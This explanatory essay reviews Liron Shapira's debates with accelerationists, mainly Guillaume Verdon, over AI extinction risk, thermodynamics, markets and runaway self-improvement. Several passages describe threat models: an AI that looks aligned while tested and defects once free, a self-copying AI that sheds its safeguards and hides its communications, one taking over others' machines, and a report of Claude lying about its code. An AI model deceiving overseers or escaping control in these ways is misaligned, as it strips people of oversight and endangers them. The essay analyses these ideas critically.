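# Liron Shapira's critiques of effective accelerationism and Guillaume Verdon

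## Who Shapira and Verdon are, and how their argument developed

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and favours the fastest possible technological growth, including in AI. Its two founders posted under the pseudonyms "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos, and "Bayeslord". The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research into AI's dangers. E/acc's supporters oppose AI safety advocates, who think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and often want to slow it down. Accelerationists call these advocates "doomers", a label some of the advocates have adopted.

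Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. In July 2026 he told Steve Hsu, a fellow physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, that fear of AI was "the only ideology" he met when he came to the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he had wanted to provide a counterweight. He thinks progress follows from the laws of thermodynamics, so trying to stop it is futile as well as harmful. He worries most that one company or country will get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the rest. He therefore supports open-source models, which anyone can copy and run, and is suspicious of rules that would draw AI labs closer to the state. He also thinks that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely, much as researchers who explore dangerous viruses may end up leaking one.

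Critics have sometimes thought that e/acc supporters would be content with an AI that kills everyone. A defender of the movement called this a smear on the LessWrong forum page *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, and said the real disagreement was over belief in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". Some of Verdon's own remarks lend the critics support, though. When Hsu asked him about people who would accept no substitute for humanity, Verdon replied that every tribe competes to persist. He later said he was "at peace" with all the paths ahead, including one with machines "completely unanchored from humans". In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, Shapira (2025) said more bluntly that accelerationists think AI doom is unlikely because it would be an "illegal exception" to their rule that faster technology is always the best bet.

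### Two careers

Verdon worked on quantum computing, particularly machine learning for quantum computers, at Google's parent company Alphabet. He then founded Extropic, which designs chips that use physical noise to draw samples from probability distributions. For more than a year, he ran the Beff Jezos account without revealing his identity. Forbes identified him in December 2023 after comparing recordings of his voice, and Verdon confirmed it. He first debated Shapira before the Forbes report, under the Beff Jezos pseudonym.

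Liron Shapira came from the start-up world, and at the end of 2023 he was running Relationship Hero, a counselling company, and investing in other people's start-ups. On Twitter he argued that AI was likely to kill everyone and that most cryptocurrency ventures had no use. He took his views on AI largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on LessWrong made the case for AI extinction risk long before today's chatbots existed. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, an interview that Theo Jaffee recorded in December 2023, Shapira could name no firm disagreement with Yudkowsky on the core argument, and rated his own grasp of the theory as "undergraduate level" by comparison. He is best understood as an advocate and debater. The one research contribution he mentions is a concept called goal-completeness, which he describes as small.

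Shapira is also a moderate activist. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* reproduces his notes to an October 2024 interview with two protesters who had barricaded the doors of OpenAI. In them, he says he did not belong to their group, "but I am a member of PauseAI", a volunteer organisation that lobbies governments to halt the development of more capable AI. He does not object to technology outside AI, and he titled a late chapter of his 2023 debate with the accelerationists "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'".

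### The argument from 2023 to 2026

E/acc's two founders, still anonymous, debated AI safety with Nathan Labenz and others on 11 March 2023 in the podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Shapira joined the debate that September in a Space, a live audio room on X. The discussion lasted nearly four hours and dealt mainly with whether an AI could improve itself beyond human control. Bayeslord entered about an hour in and Verdon some nine minutes later, so Shapira spent much of the evening arguing with other people.

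In December 2023, weeks after Forbes identified him, Verdon explained e/acc's physics and politics in a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The interview is the fullest early statement of his views for a general audience.

Shapira launched his own podcast, Doom Debates, in June 2024, and he says the X Space helped persuade him that debating AI doom was his "calling". In its first months he argued with a pseudonymous OpenAI employee called Roon, the chemist Lee Cronin and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of doom at 99.999%, higher than Shapira's own estimate. Between debates he recorded "Liron Reacts" episodes, in which he goes through someone else's interview and objects point by point. The format lets him answer people who have not agreed to come on the show, and he eventually recorded an episode on Verdon's Fridman interview.

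In October 2025, Shapira posted a thread on X disputing Extropic's claims for its chip. On 30 December 2025, he re-released the 2023 debate with a new introduction. In 2026, he debated Lumpenspace, another pseudonymous accelerationist, on whether e/acc's premises support its conclusions. By then the dispute, which had begun over AI, also covered Verdon's company and his willingness to defend himself.

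### The second debate that has not happened

Shapira taunted Verdon in the re-release, calling the X Space "the only time Beff Jezos has ever not been too chicken to debate me".

Verdon does not seem to have given a reason for not meeting Shapira again. But in July 2026 he told Hsu that he wanted to challenge the doomers and have them challenge him, and that he was "happy to debate anyone one-on-one", which, taken literally, includes Shapira.

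Verdon's record suggests that he doesn't avoid opponents in general. In early 2024 he debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and is at least as alarmed about AI as Shapira. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a critical review, credited Verdon with "excellent questions", many of them without good answers, but complained that he shifted between a bold persona and a civil one without fully owning or disowning what either had said. Verdon has also debated Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who promotes a rival programme called d/acc that would speed up defensive technologies first. Buterin also takes the risk of extinction seriously, and in late 2023 he put it at about 10%.

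So the general charge of cowardice looks weak. The narrower complaint that Verdon has never debated Shapira alone still holds, and Shapira has some reason to want that, since it is hard to press an opponent in a crowded audio room. But calling someone "too chicken" is a poor way to invite him to debate, and declining to debate one particular critic is poor evidence about whose arguments are right.

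### Shapira's number

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. In the December 2023 interview, Shapira gave his as 50% by 2040, which he called a ballpark that could also be written as 10 to 90%. He has since changed the date to 2050 but kept the 50% estimate.

Critics say such figures have no basis. Shapira answered that anyone making a decision has to use a single probability, and that his range reflects several incompatible pictures of the future. In one, governments coordinate and stop AI in time. In another, the labs race ahead until AI "fooms", meaning that AI starts improving AI and capability rises rapidly. He also argued that almost everyone would agree 0.01% is too low, given how many routes to disaster are plausible, so a vague but defensible number lies somewhere between 0.01% and 50%.

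This is an argument against tiny probabilities, but it doesn't favor 50% over 10%. Shapira more or less conceded this. He was content to leave Buterin at 10% because he thinks either figure is high enough to act on.

Jaffee also objected that people have lived with nuclear weapons for some eighty years without catastrophe, so they may intuitively overestimate the risk of doom. Shapira replied that if the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years is 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 45%. Our survival is therefore weak evidence against the 1% estimate. He added that near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, are separate evidence for it. This seems right for nuclear weapons, but AI has no comparable list of near-extinctions from which to derive an annual rate.

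He would go to 60% or perhaps 70% by 2060, but hardly any higher. He said that if foom had still not arrived by then, he would start to doubt his own assumptions.

### The three claims of June 2026

Two more terms are needed here. A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at reaching goals across almost all domains. Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. On 6 June 2026, at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against a line of challengers, while the audience raised flags to move on to the next one:

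1. "Godlike" superintelligence is coming soon.
2. We will not align the first superintelligences.
3. Even with aligned superintelligence, the equilibrium is lethal.

By "soon" Shapira meant roughly the next ten years, though he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". By "godlike" he meant something that would astonish us as much as the human society of 2046 would astonish a person from the year zero. He claimed no special insight into dates and deferred to professional forecasters, with five or ten years of uncertainty either way. All this makes the first claim easier to defend, and it means that a critic who expects superintelligence in the 2040s does not really disagree with him.

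The first challenger, Igor, raised two difficulties. He said that each new generation of AI takes exponentially more electricity to train, and that a godlike one might need more than the Earth can supply. He also said that intelligence might be like the smoothness of a polished ball, with humans already close to the limit. Shapira answered the first by pointing out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and that engineers have already beaten biology at capturing sunlight, since a solar panel is more efficient than a leaf. The flags went up before he reached the second, which looks harder to answer, because the brain's efficiency shows that human-level intelligence can run on little power but not how far intelligence can go beyond that level.

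For the second claim, he compared AI labs to a teacher who cannot tell from a test whether a student has learned the subject or found ways to cheat. He said the labs judge models mostly by their outputs, with only a limited look inside, so a model could look aligned while people are checking and do something else once it is free.

Ishan, the next challenger, thought this assumed, without saying so, that an AI would want to kill people. He argued that a new neural network starts blank, and that when Anthropic's model Claude lies about the code it has written, the fault lies in a badly specified training goal. Shapira declined to argue about Claude. He asked the audience to imagine predicting biological life before any existed: something complicated and self-copying that would eventually arise on some planets and then spread. He called this an attractor state, and said that self-replicating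 superintelligent software was another. Most AIs might be pleasant, he argued, but a single one that cared about copying itself, and built successors without its original safeguards, would be enough for humans to lose control, as the authors of computer viruses sometimes have.

This argument differs from the one about the cheating student and is probably better, because it does not assume that training normally produces deception. It does assume that a single runaway AI could beat every defender, including all the well-behaved AIs, and Shapira asserted this more than he argued for it. Ishan's request for evidence was still largely unanswered when the flags rose. A third challenger, Slava, suggested that future AI would consist of teams of agents whose messages people could read. Shapira accepted this for systems designed in the ordinary way, but said that a replicator would have every reason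 to stop being readable.

The virus picture relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Verdon denies that this applies to present systems. He told Hsu that doomers project human greed onto machines that now have "little to no interest in self-persistence", though he acknowledged that people could build machines that do have such an interest.

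Another challenger at LessOnline, Peter, expected a true superintelligence to value life more than we do. Shapira replied with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He said an AI clever enough to steer the world towards a good state could use the same skill to steer it towards one where all humans are dead. This shows at most that such an AI is possible. To argue that anyone is likely to build one, he has to fall back on the cheating student and the virus.

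If Shapira's second claim is right, the first superintelligences will already be out of control. His third claim is that even if the labs do solve alignment, the balance that follows will be deadly. Someone who accepts that superintelligence is coming therefore has to refute both claims. The links he published with the debate include an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on the "dream time", which Shapira glosses as "the era of slack before resources tighten". This suggests that the threat he has in mind is competition.

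Stated like that, the three claims make doom sound nearly certain, yet Shapira's P(doom) is 50%. He explained in 2023 that he deliberately lowers his estimate to account for "unknown unknowns", including the chance that he does not know what he is talking about.

The third claim conflicts most directly with Verdon's programme. Verdon wants many competing AIs, spread as widely as possible, so that none can dominate. Shapira thinks people could lose everything in a world of many AIs, even if each did what its owner wanted.

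## Whether physics and markets make faster growth good

Verdon's wish for many competing AIs is part of a broader view that living things, companies and computers are all ways of finding energy and using it up. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out this view in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the movement's founding posts. Verdon discusses the same ideas seventeen months later, at much greater length, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

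### From sunlight to capitalism

The argument starts from dissipation-driven adaptation, a hypothesis by the physicist Jeremy England. England thinks that when energy keeps flowing through matter, the matter tends to settle into structures that absorbed and dissipated energy well while they were forming. Verdon thinks life is such a structure. He told Fridman that life is "a sort of fire" that seeks out free energy (energy that can do work), and that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass.

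Verdon then extends the argument to the economy. He sees evolution as the same tendency at work on things that copy themselves, and intelligence as a quicker form of it, since an animal that can spot patterns finds food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. In his view, companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the more useful ones, is a kind of intelligence. E/acc calls markets and technology, seen as one self-improving system, techno-capital.

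On this view, civilisation already tends to use more and more energy, and e/acc proposes to help it do so. The founders call this following the "will of the universe". They measure progress on the Kardashev scale. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as reaches the Earth in sunlight, which is roughly ten thousand times what people use today. A Type II civilisation uses the Sun's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses a galaxy's.

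The claims so far describe what tends to happen. Verdon made the value judgement in one short remark to Fridman, which he called the core thesis: "that process is good and we should keep it going".

### What the heat formula supports

The founding post claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. It credits this to a result associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. England built on the same result in his 2013 paper on the physics of self-replication. In its simplest form, for a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, it reads:

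P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the system releases along the path, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The reversed path is the same sequence of events run backwards, with whatever was driving it also run backwards. Suppose a molecule changes shape and releases 10kT of heat, about half of what a cell gets from splitting one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The ratio is e^10, so the change is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse, and the same relation explains why broken eggs don't reassemble.

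But Verdon needs to compare two different futures, and for that the formula isn't enough. Say path A releases 10kT and path B releases 20kT. Dividing one equation by the other gives:

P(B) / P(A) = e^10 × P(B reversed) / P(A reversed)

B's extra heat raises its likelihood relative to A's by a factor of 22,000. But if B's reversal is a billion times less likely than A's, B is still about 45,000 times less likely than A. Heat alone does not determine how likely B is relative to A, which also depends on the barriers to each. A newspaper in a drawer slowly turns yellow instead of burning, even though burning would release much more heat and be harder to undo.

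England's 2013 result doesn't close the gap either. He derived the least heat that a self-copying thing must give off, given how fast it multiplies, how durable it is and how its internal entropy changes. That limit doesn't cause anything to grow. His adaptation hypothesis is about which structures appear, but it concerns how well they absorbed and dissipated energy while reaching their present form. Verdon turns it into a forecast that the biggest energy users will win.

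Others have made this complaint more bluntly. On the LessWrong page *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter who uses thermodynamics at work explained the second law with gas spreading through a box, and could see no connection to a social mission. The example is slightly unfair to Verdon, because he relies on the physics of systems kept away from equilibrium, which it represents poorly. But he has still not explained how that physics connects to a social mission.

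Verdon qualified this claim, telling Fridman that it is only a statistical statement and that we are not "on stiff rails". Yet he also compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether they believe in it or not. These positions are in tension, since gravity doesn't need a movement to promote it. Verdon thinks growth does, because he believes pessimism makes decline more likely. If he is right, the outcome depends partly on what people choose, and they need a reason to choose growth beyond the fact that things tend that way.

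Verdon has a similar difficulty with prediction. He refuses to give a P(doom) because he says the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate it, but he also says that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically". A physical tendency might conceivably support the claim that the future will be grander, but the claim that it will be better needs a separate argument.

### Energy as a measure of progress

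A reader made this point in a comment under the founding post. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor declines to treat her on the grounds that the universe wills her nitrogen and phosphorus to feed younger organisms. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that gives your mother no reason to forgo treatment. This is the old objection that you cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" unless one of the premises is a value.

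Verdon's partial answer is that everyone needs some measure of progress and energy is a good one. He thinks effective altruists' focus on pleasure and suffering could lead them to approve of people who wire up their brains for pleasure or scroll TikTok forever, whereas energy is objective and hard to game. Energy is indeed hard to fake, but it is easy to waste. A forest fire releases a forest's stored energy far faster than the living trees do. Verdon could reply that the living forest will dissipate more energy over a thousand years, and he'd probably be right, but someone would still have to choose that timescale.

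Another commenter on the LessWrong page suggested how clever people might arrive at such a measure. They notice that energy use goes along with things they like, adopt it as a stand-in, forget that it was a stand-in, and then discard the original goals when the two conflict. This is speculation about other people's psychology, but it identifies the danger of treating a stand-in as the goal. Energy use has tracked human welfare fairly well because humans were using the energy. If AIs used it for their own purposes, energy use could keep rising even after all humans had died.

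The founders partly anticipate this. They profess no special loyalty to biological life, and say there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligences because unconscious minds would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. A critic on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identified this as a central disagreement. The claim is important to Verdon's case because, without it, the largest civilisation could be one with no conscious minds, but the founding post does not derive it.

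Verdon also has a better argument, which doesn't rely on thermodynamics. A larger civilisation could support many more people living much better lives, and he thinks we have a responsibility to them. Shapira doesn't object to technology outside AI, so he can agree with much of this. The record of past technology is encouraging, but people generally survived its failures and could fix them. The two sides disagree about whether the same would be true of superintelligence.

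### Markets as a filter for AI

Verdon expects AI to be aligned mostly through ordinary commerce. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does. Customers who are liable for their own products won't build them with unreliable AI, so developers will compete to make AI that does what people want. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. "The market will exhibit caution", he said, because nobody puts money into things that harm them.

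When Fridman objected that real markets contain manipulation and bad information, Verdon said this was why free speech mattered. Fridman also read him four proposals from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others: access for outside auditors, a third of AI research budgets for safety, mandatory precautions once a model shows dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the one-third figure arbitrary and predicted that auditing firms would appear anyway because buyers would want proof of reliability. He had already endorsed liability, so he partly agreed with Bengio and Hinton.

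It also means that his market relies on courts. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to test its product, but damages deter only up to the value of what the company owns, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. Verdon's mechanism should work well for harms such as a chatbot's bad tax advice, but it is weakest for human extinction, the case Shapira cares about.

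Verdon distrusts ties between AI labs and the state because he fears a cartel with "absolute power over the people". He thinks civilisation should spread control of AI over many organisations, since people can be corrupted or bought. He draws an analogy with quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many components so that a fault in one does not destroy it.

His example was OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks before the interview and taken him back within days. Verdon said a couple of board members had enough power to bring the company down, and he was right that this made OpenAI fragile. He told Fridman that he wanted "fault tolerant progress", and the fault he wanted to guard against was an interruption. But a system that keeps going whatever any one organisation does will also keep going if it is heading towards a terrible outcome.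 The analogy is also limited because error correction works best when faults are local and independent. If all the labs train their models in much the same way, the models may well go wrong in the same way.

The founding post gives another reason for variety, Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology. In the founders' version, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an industry's capital grows at 1% a year and the other half at 3%. The average growth rate is 2%, and it rises at first by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster-growing half becomes a larger share of the total. If all the capital grew at 2%, the average would stay at 2%. This is a fair case for letting firms experiment, but "fitness" here just means growth, so the calculation applies equally to firms that sell harmful products such as heroin.

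Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, accepts Verdon's evolutionary picture but concludes that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Fridman put this to Verdon, who replied that humans are doing the selecting. "Right now", he said, people run the AIs that are useful to them, and he doubted that AIs alone would outcompete humans working with AIs. The reply is reasonable as a description of 2023, but it depends on humans remaining the customers. If humans were instead the ones being selected, they might have no say in what they became.

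Shapira's objection is close to Hendrycks's. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, which he released in May 2026, Shapira said he expected Hanson's "dream time" to end in "an all-out fight for resources" among AIs. The AIs that put everything into survival and replication would win, and customers would have no say in the outcome. Neither Shapira nor Hendrycks has shown when selection by force would replace selection by customers, or whether it must.

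Verdon was more moderate than his movement's name suggests. He told Fridman that the best balance between central and dispersed control is "always somewhere in the middle", and that he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. Fridman said that slowing down and speeding up can each either concentrate power or spread it. Verdon described d/acc, the programme of Buterin, his later debate opponent, as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and the safety movement. Countering fear of AI is a sensible reason to start a movement, but it makes the case for acceleration depend on how cautious everyone else is, which has nothing to do with the laws of physics.

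### Whether property rights would protect humans

Some optimists think markets could protect us even from superintelligent AIs that do not share our values. Kelvin Santos defended this view against Shapira in June 2024. According to the notes to Doom Debates' *AI Doom Debate* (2024), Santos expected economic competition to keep AIs sufficiently aligned until they became superintelligent. After that, he thought humans and AIs might share a cryptocurrency-based money system. The AIs would respect ownership, and humans could keep a useful share of the world's capital and spend it on what they value.

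Shapira called such scenarios "wishful thinking". He thought it much more likely that the first uncontrollable AI would correctly realise "what dodos we are in both senses of the word", meaning stupid and soon extinct. In his view, people respect property because others can force them to, and nobody could force a superintelligence to do anything. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks contracts or blockchains enforce themselves, but it does not explain why an AI with other powerful AIs around it would find theft worthwhile.

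On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Guive Assadi argued that people might be able to live off their investments even if AIs didn't want to hire them for anything (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026). He argued that AIs would leave those investments alone because taking them could upset the capital markets that the AIs themselves relied on. Peter Salib argued on the same podcast that AIs that could own property, make contracts and sue would have less reason to attack humans (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025).

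Assadi's argument improves on the idea that AIs will be honest traders, because it gives them a selfish motive. But it depends on the AIs seeing an attack on human property as a threat to their own, and history gives reason to doubt that they would. Colonial powers protected their settlers' land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there, and their capital markets still worked well. The argument also depends on a settled economy of many AIs. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, restated the scenario as a world around 2100 in which AIs had been taking part in the economy for decades. Shapira expects the trouble to start with the first AI that nobody can control, which might appear before such an economy develops.

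### Lumpenspace and the value of intelligence

Lumpenspace, Shapira's opponent in the May 2026 debate, supports acceleration without relying on Verdon's physics. Asked about Verdon's philosophy, he said "I don't care much about thermodynamics" and described himself as being on "Team Intelligence". He gave perhaps a 30% chance that biological humans will be gone within about two generations, and a close to zero chance that nothing of value will exist. He would not call the first outcome elimination, saying instead that humans would be "superseded", and he was content with that.

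Lumpenspace's confidence rests on rejecting orthogonality, the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. He asked Shapira to compare an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person. He argued that the more intelligent an animal is, the more varied its goals are, the better it can revise them, and the more it wants to become smarter. An AI that could beat humanity and then fill the universe with paperclips would have "godlike means" and "insect-like ends", and Lumpenspace said no such AI would ever exist because it would find paperclips boring.

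Shapira asked where the boredom would come from. He described a program that can plan a route to any goal, and whose owner types in "paperclips". Nobody, he said, has programmed it to get bored after twenty years. He also cited Jiro, the sushi chef in a well-known documentary, as an intelligent man who has devoted his life to a narrow aim. Lumpenspace replied that one couldn't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting to be the world's best at sudoku. Shapira conceded some correlation between intelligence and richer goals, but thought it far too weak to rely on for safety.

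Neither set of examples is strong evidence. The animals all came from one evolutionary history, so they are a poor guide to minds that engineers build in another way. Shapira's program has its goal written directly into its code, whereas today's AI models acquire whatever goals they have through training. The program helps show that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is possible, but not that one is likely.

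Lumpenspace had said that an AI with a fixed, simple goal would not exist. Late in the debate, he conceded that an AI could pursue uninteresting goals, but predicted that others which wanted intelligence for its own sake would outcompete it.

Shapira had a good answer to the prediction. An AI that wanted only to copy itself would still research ways to become smarter and post intelligent guards around its territory, because both would help it make copies. It would stop when more intelligence was no longer worth the resources. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would keep devoting resources to it past that point, and it is hard to see why this would be an advantage.

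Lumpenspace's best reply was that self-improvement changes what an agent wants. He pointed out that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, and humans now use condoms. This is good evidence that goals can drift as minds grow more capable, but not that they drift towards anything we would value. It should also worry anyone who hopes to give an AI good goals and have it keep them.

The two men were closer on whether the future has to be human. Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and would accept digital descendants who did not carry his genes. He objects to people who start from that position and end up endorsing "whatever comes and conquers everything", even if it is more like a cancer. He associated this shift with Robin Hanson's view of AIs as our descendants. His complaint that winning does not make a successor worth having is his nearest equivalent to the reader's objection about the doctor.

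Lumpenspace answered that an Australopithecus would have been terrified by a modern city, and that we should be glad our ancestors did not manage to "align us". Shapira guessed, with no survey to support the figure, that at least 20% of all the humans who have ever lived would broadly approve of modern life if it were fully described to them, despite disliking parts of it. He could accept that much moral change, but thought Lumpenspace would accept a complete break. Lumpenspace also objected that humans of 5,000 years ago are too easy a comparison, since Shapira himself expects superintelligence to be as far above us as we are above much simpler animals. Shapira answered that we, unlike rats, can ask what the world will be like in a hundred years. We can therefore object to our replacements, though it remains unclear how similar to us a successor would have to be before Shapira stopped objecting.

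## Whether superintelligence could escape human control

People can influence their successors only while they still control what happens. The X Space in September 2023 was mainly about whether they would keep that control. Shapira, in *Doom Debates*, divides the recording into twenty chapters, whose titles give topics and times but not who argued what. Foom and the difference between tools and agents came up before Bayeslord and Verdon arrived, so other people must have opened the accelerationists' case on both.

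The positions are clearer in two transcripts from the same year. In early March 2023, Verdon and Bayeslord talked in another X Space with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist sympathetic to e/acc, and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a rough transcript of that conversation. Shapira discussed many of the same topics in his December 2023 interview with Theo Jaffee.

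### Whether self-improvement would run away

Shapira thinks foom, an AI's rapid self-improvement, follows almost by logic from building a good enough problem-solver. Being smarter helps with nearly any goal, so a machine that was better than people at finding ways to reach goals would also find that it could reach them by improving itself. In his view, humans have already begun a slow version of this by building AI, because we can't easily rewrite our own brains.

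In the March Space, Andreessen summarised the philosopher Nick Land, saying that science, technology and finance had combined a few centuries ago to start an intelligence explosion, and that a modern company is already a crude AI. If so, AI is the next stage of a process that people have lived through and mostly benefited from. But people did the work at every earlier stage, and foom concerns what happens once AI can do that work without them.

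The two sides disagree about whether AI progress would speed up, hold steady or slow down. Suppose AI takes a year to double in capability. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, and the whole series fits into two years unless a physical limit stops it first. If every doubling takes a year, growth is fast but steady. If each takes 10% longer than the last, growth slows down. AI's help with research tends to shorten the doubling time, while the growing difficulty of finding improvements tends to lengthen it.

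For self-improvement to produce superintelligence, it must also be possible to be much more intelligent than humans. At LessOnline in 2026, Shapira ran out of time before answering Igor's suggestion that humans might already be close to the limit of intelligence, but he had given Jaffee an answer in 2023. He said that evolution produced human intelligence in a few steps from other apes, and that our heads might have kept growing if childbirth and the brain's energy needs had not limited their size. He also thought that a person in 1800 could have understood relativity if a visitor had explained it, which suggests that people are slow to discover ideas they are able to understand.

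The point about evolution is stronger. Skull size doesn't limit a data centre, so it would be surprising if humans happened to have the highest possible intelligence. The relativity example is weaker, because physicists also needed measurements to find out which ideas were true. A cleverer thinker in 1800 might have come up with relativity along with several wrong theories.

Shapira now seems to rely much less on foom. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), he gave it a probability of only 10%. If both figures cover the same period, at least 40 points of his 50% estimate of doom must come from slower disasters, and an accelerationist who refuted foom would leave most of that estimate unchanged. He may mean only an especially sudden kind of foom, but none of the three claims he defended at LessOnline mentions foom.

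### When a tool becomes an agent

Masad told a story about how easily people mistake a tool for something more. When Replit's AI couldn't fix a user's program, it asked him for a screenshot, though it could not interpret one and nobody had programmed it to ask. The request unnerved the user, and magazines presented the episode as a machine getting out of control. According to diyhpl.us, Masad thought the request was reasonable and "cool", and blamed the reaction on old myths about uncontrollable technology. He was right that an unexpected request is poor evidence of a hidden purpose.

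Shapira argued that an ordinary request could lead an AI to escape human control, even if it had not been behaving strangely and nobody had given it a wish to escape. He asked Jaffee to imagine typing a request for a script that would set up a web server, run a profitable business on it and send the user the money. GPT-4 could not write such a script, which Shapira said was why it was not yet dangerous. A much more capable model might succeed, and might also work out that a program that improved itself and took over other people's machines would earn more than an honest website.

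He added that the machinery for reaching goals is enormous but the goal itself can be very short, so the difference between a helpful system and a harmful one is always small. He first put that difference at "one bit", but when Jaffee asked for evidence, he said it might be a few sentences of English.

Developers have since done much of what Shapira described by running language models in loops with access to tools. The resulting agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Shapira was right that turning a chatbot into an agent would not require a new kind of mind, but he went too far in saying that intelligence is "the only variable that matters". An agent also needs accounts, money and computing power, and people can withhold all of these.

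Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who is much more optimistic about alignment than Shapira, has argued with him over whether agents could break away from their training. According to Shapira, Pope thinks training explains even something as novel as the Moon landings, because the engineers had learned about orbits from physics textbooks. Shapira replied that evolution never rewarded anyone for reaching the Moon, and that people reasoned their way from the goal to the steps. The Moon landings are good evidence that a mind can achieve things far outside its training, but much weaker evidence for the claim Shapira needs, that an AI would acquire goals its trainers didn't want.

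### The 5% chance of doom by GPT-5

One chapter of the X Space is called "The 5% Probability of Doom by GPT-5". Shapira is the more likely source of the figure, even though the chapter begins 69 seconds after the one that marks Verdon's arrival. Verdon refuses to estimate P(doom), and three months later Shapira told Jaffee that GPT-5 might be the model that reached "the danger level". It isn't clear from the title whose estimate it was, or whether GPT-5 itself was supposed to cause the doom or only to mark the date.

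OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and humanity survived. Anyone who had been sure the model would be lethal was wrong, but someone who put the risk at 5% still expected survival with 95% probability. A person who had considered that estimate and an estimate of zero equally likely to be right would now favour zero by about 51% to 49%.

Shapira's treatment of this kind of evidence has a more serious problem. He told Jaffee that he lowers his estimate slightly whenever AI does something new without fooming, and would lower it a lot only if AI became a better chief executive than any human and still did not foom. This is consistent with his theory, which is about machines that surpass us, but it means the decisive test comes when failing it would be fatal. Jaffee mentioned that Lumpenspace had once shared Yudkowsky's fears and had changed his mind as models responded well to training. Shapira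 thought a small change was fair. The right size for that change depends on how closely today's models resemble the ones he fears, and he has no measurement of that.

### Whether chaos limits what an AI could do

Verdon thinks the world is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of doom. Bayeslord similarly said in March, according to diyhpl.us, that planning a complex system may be manageable for tomorrow and perhaps okay for next week, but is "laughable" over thousands of years. Martin Casado, of Andreessen's investment firm, went further in a clip that Shapira discussed on his show, saying, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe."

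They are right that intelligence has limits here, because small errors grow very quickly in a chaotic system. If the errors in a weather forecast double every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely gives only about ten more days of useful forecasting, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A superintelligence would face the same limit, so it could not write a detailed plan for the next century and expect events to follow it.

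Shapira replies that you can expect a much stronger chess player to beat you even if you can't foresee a single move. If you could foresee them all, you would be as good as your opponent. In the standard rating system, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points, and that forecast is reliable even though nobody can say how any particular game will go.

Chess favors the stronger player. Its rules are fixed, both sides see the whole board, and the ratings come from thousands of earlier games. A grandmaster has no advantage at roulette. The chess example shows that unpredictable moves can lead to a predictable result, but it doesn't show whether a struggle with an AI would be more like chess or roulette.

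Verdon's own ideas suggest that skill would matter a lot. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had left theoretical physics to build machines that help us "perceive, predict, and control our world". In the March Space, he argued that companies do better than central planners because they notice local problems and adjust as they go. An AI could do the same. If it could correct its mistakes faster than its opponents corrected theirs, it would not need to forecast the century.

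If nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, nobody can forecast that it will be safe either, and the people trying to contain it will have as much trouble planning as the AI does. Chaos is a good reason to distrust any precise P(doom), including Shapira's, but not a reason to think the true probability is low.

### Hardware and delay

Verdon's argument was stronger on physical inputs. In March 2023, he predicted that companies would run out of internet text to scrape, that bigger models would need nuclear power, and that many smaller, specialised models trained on private data would then have the advantage. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. But people care about only a tiny, highly patterned share of those problems, and one model can be very good at a wide range of the ones they care about.

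Bayeslord was less sure. He thought that if further progress took much more computing power, AI would become more centralised for a couple of years. His guess has turned out better. In late 2026 the strongest models still come from a few large companies, and the best open ones are some months behind.

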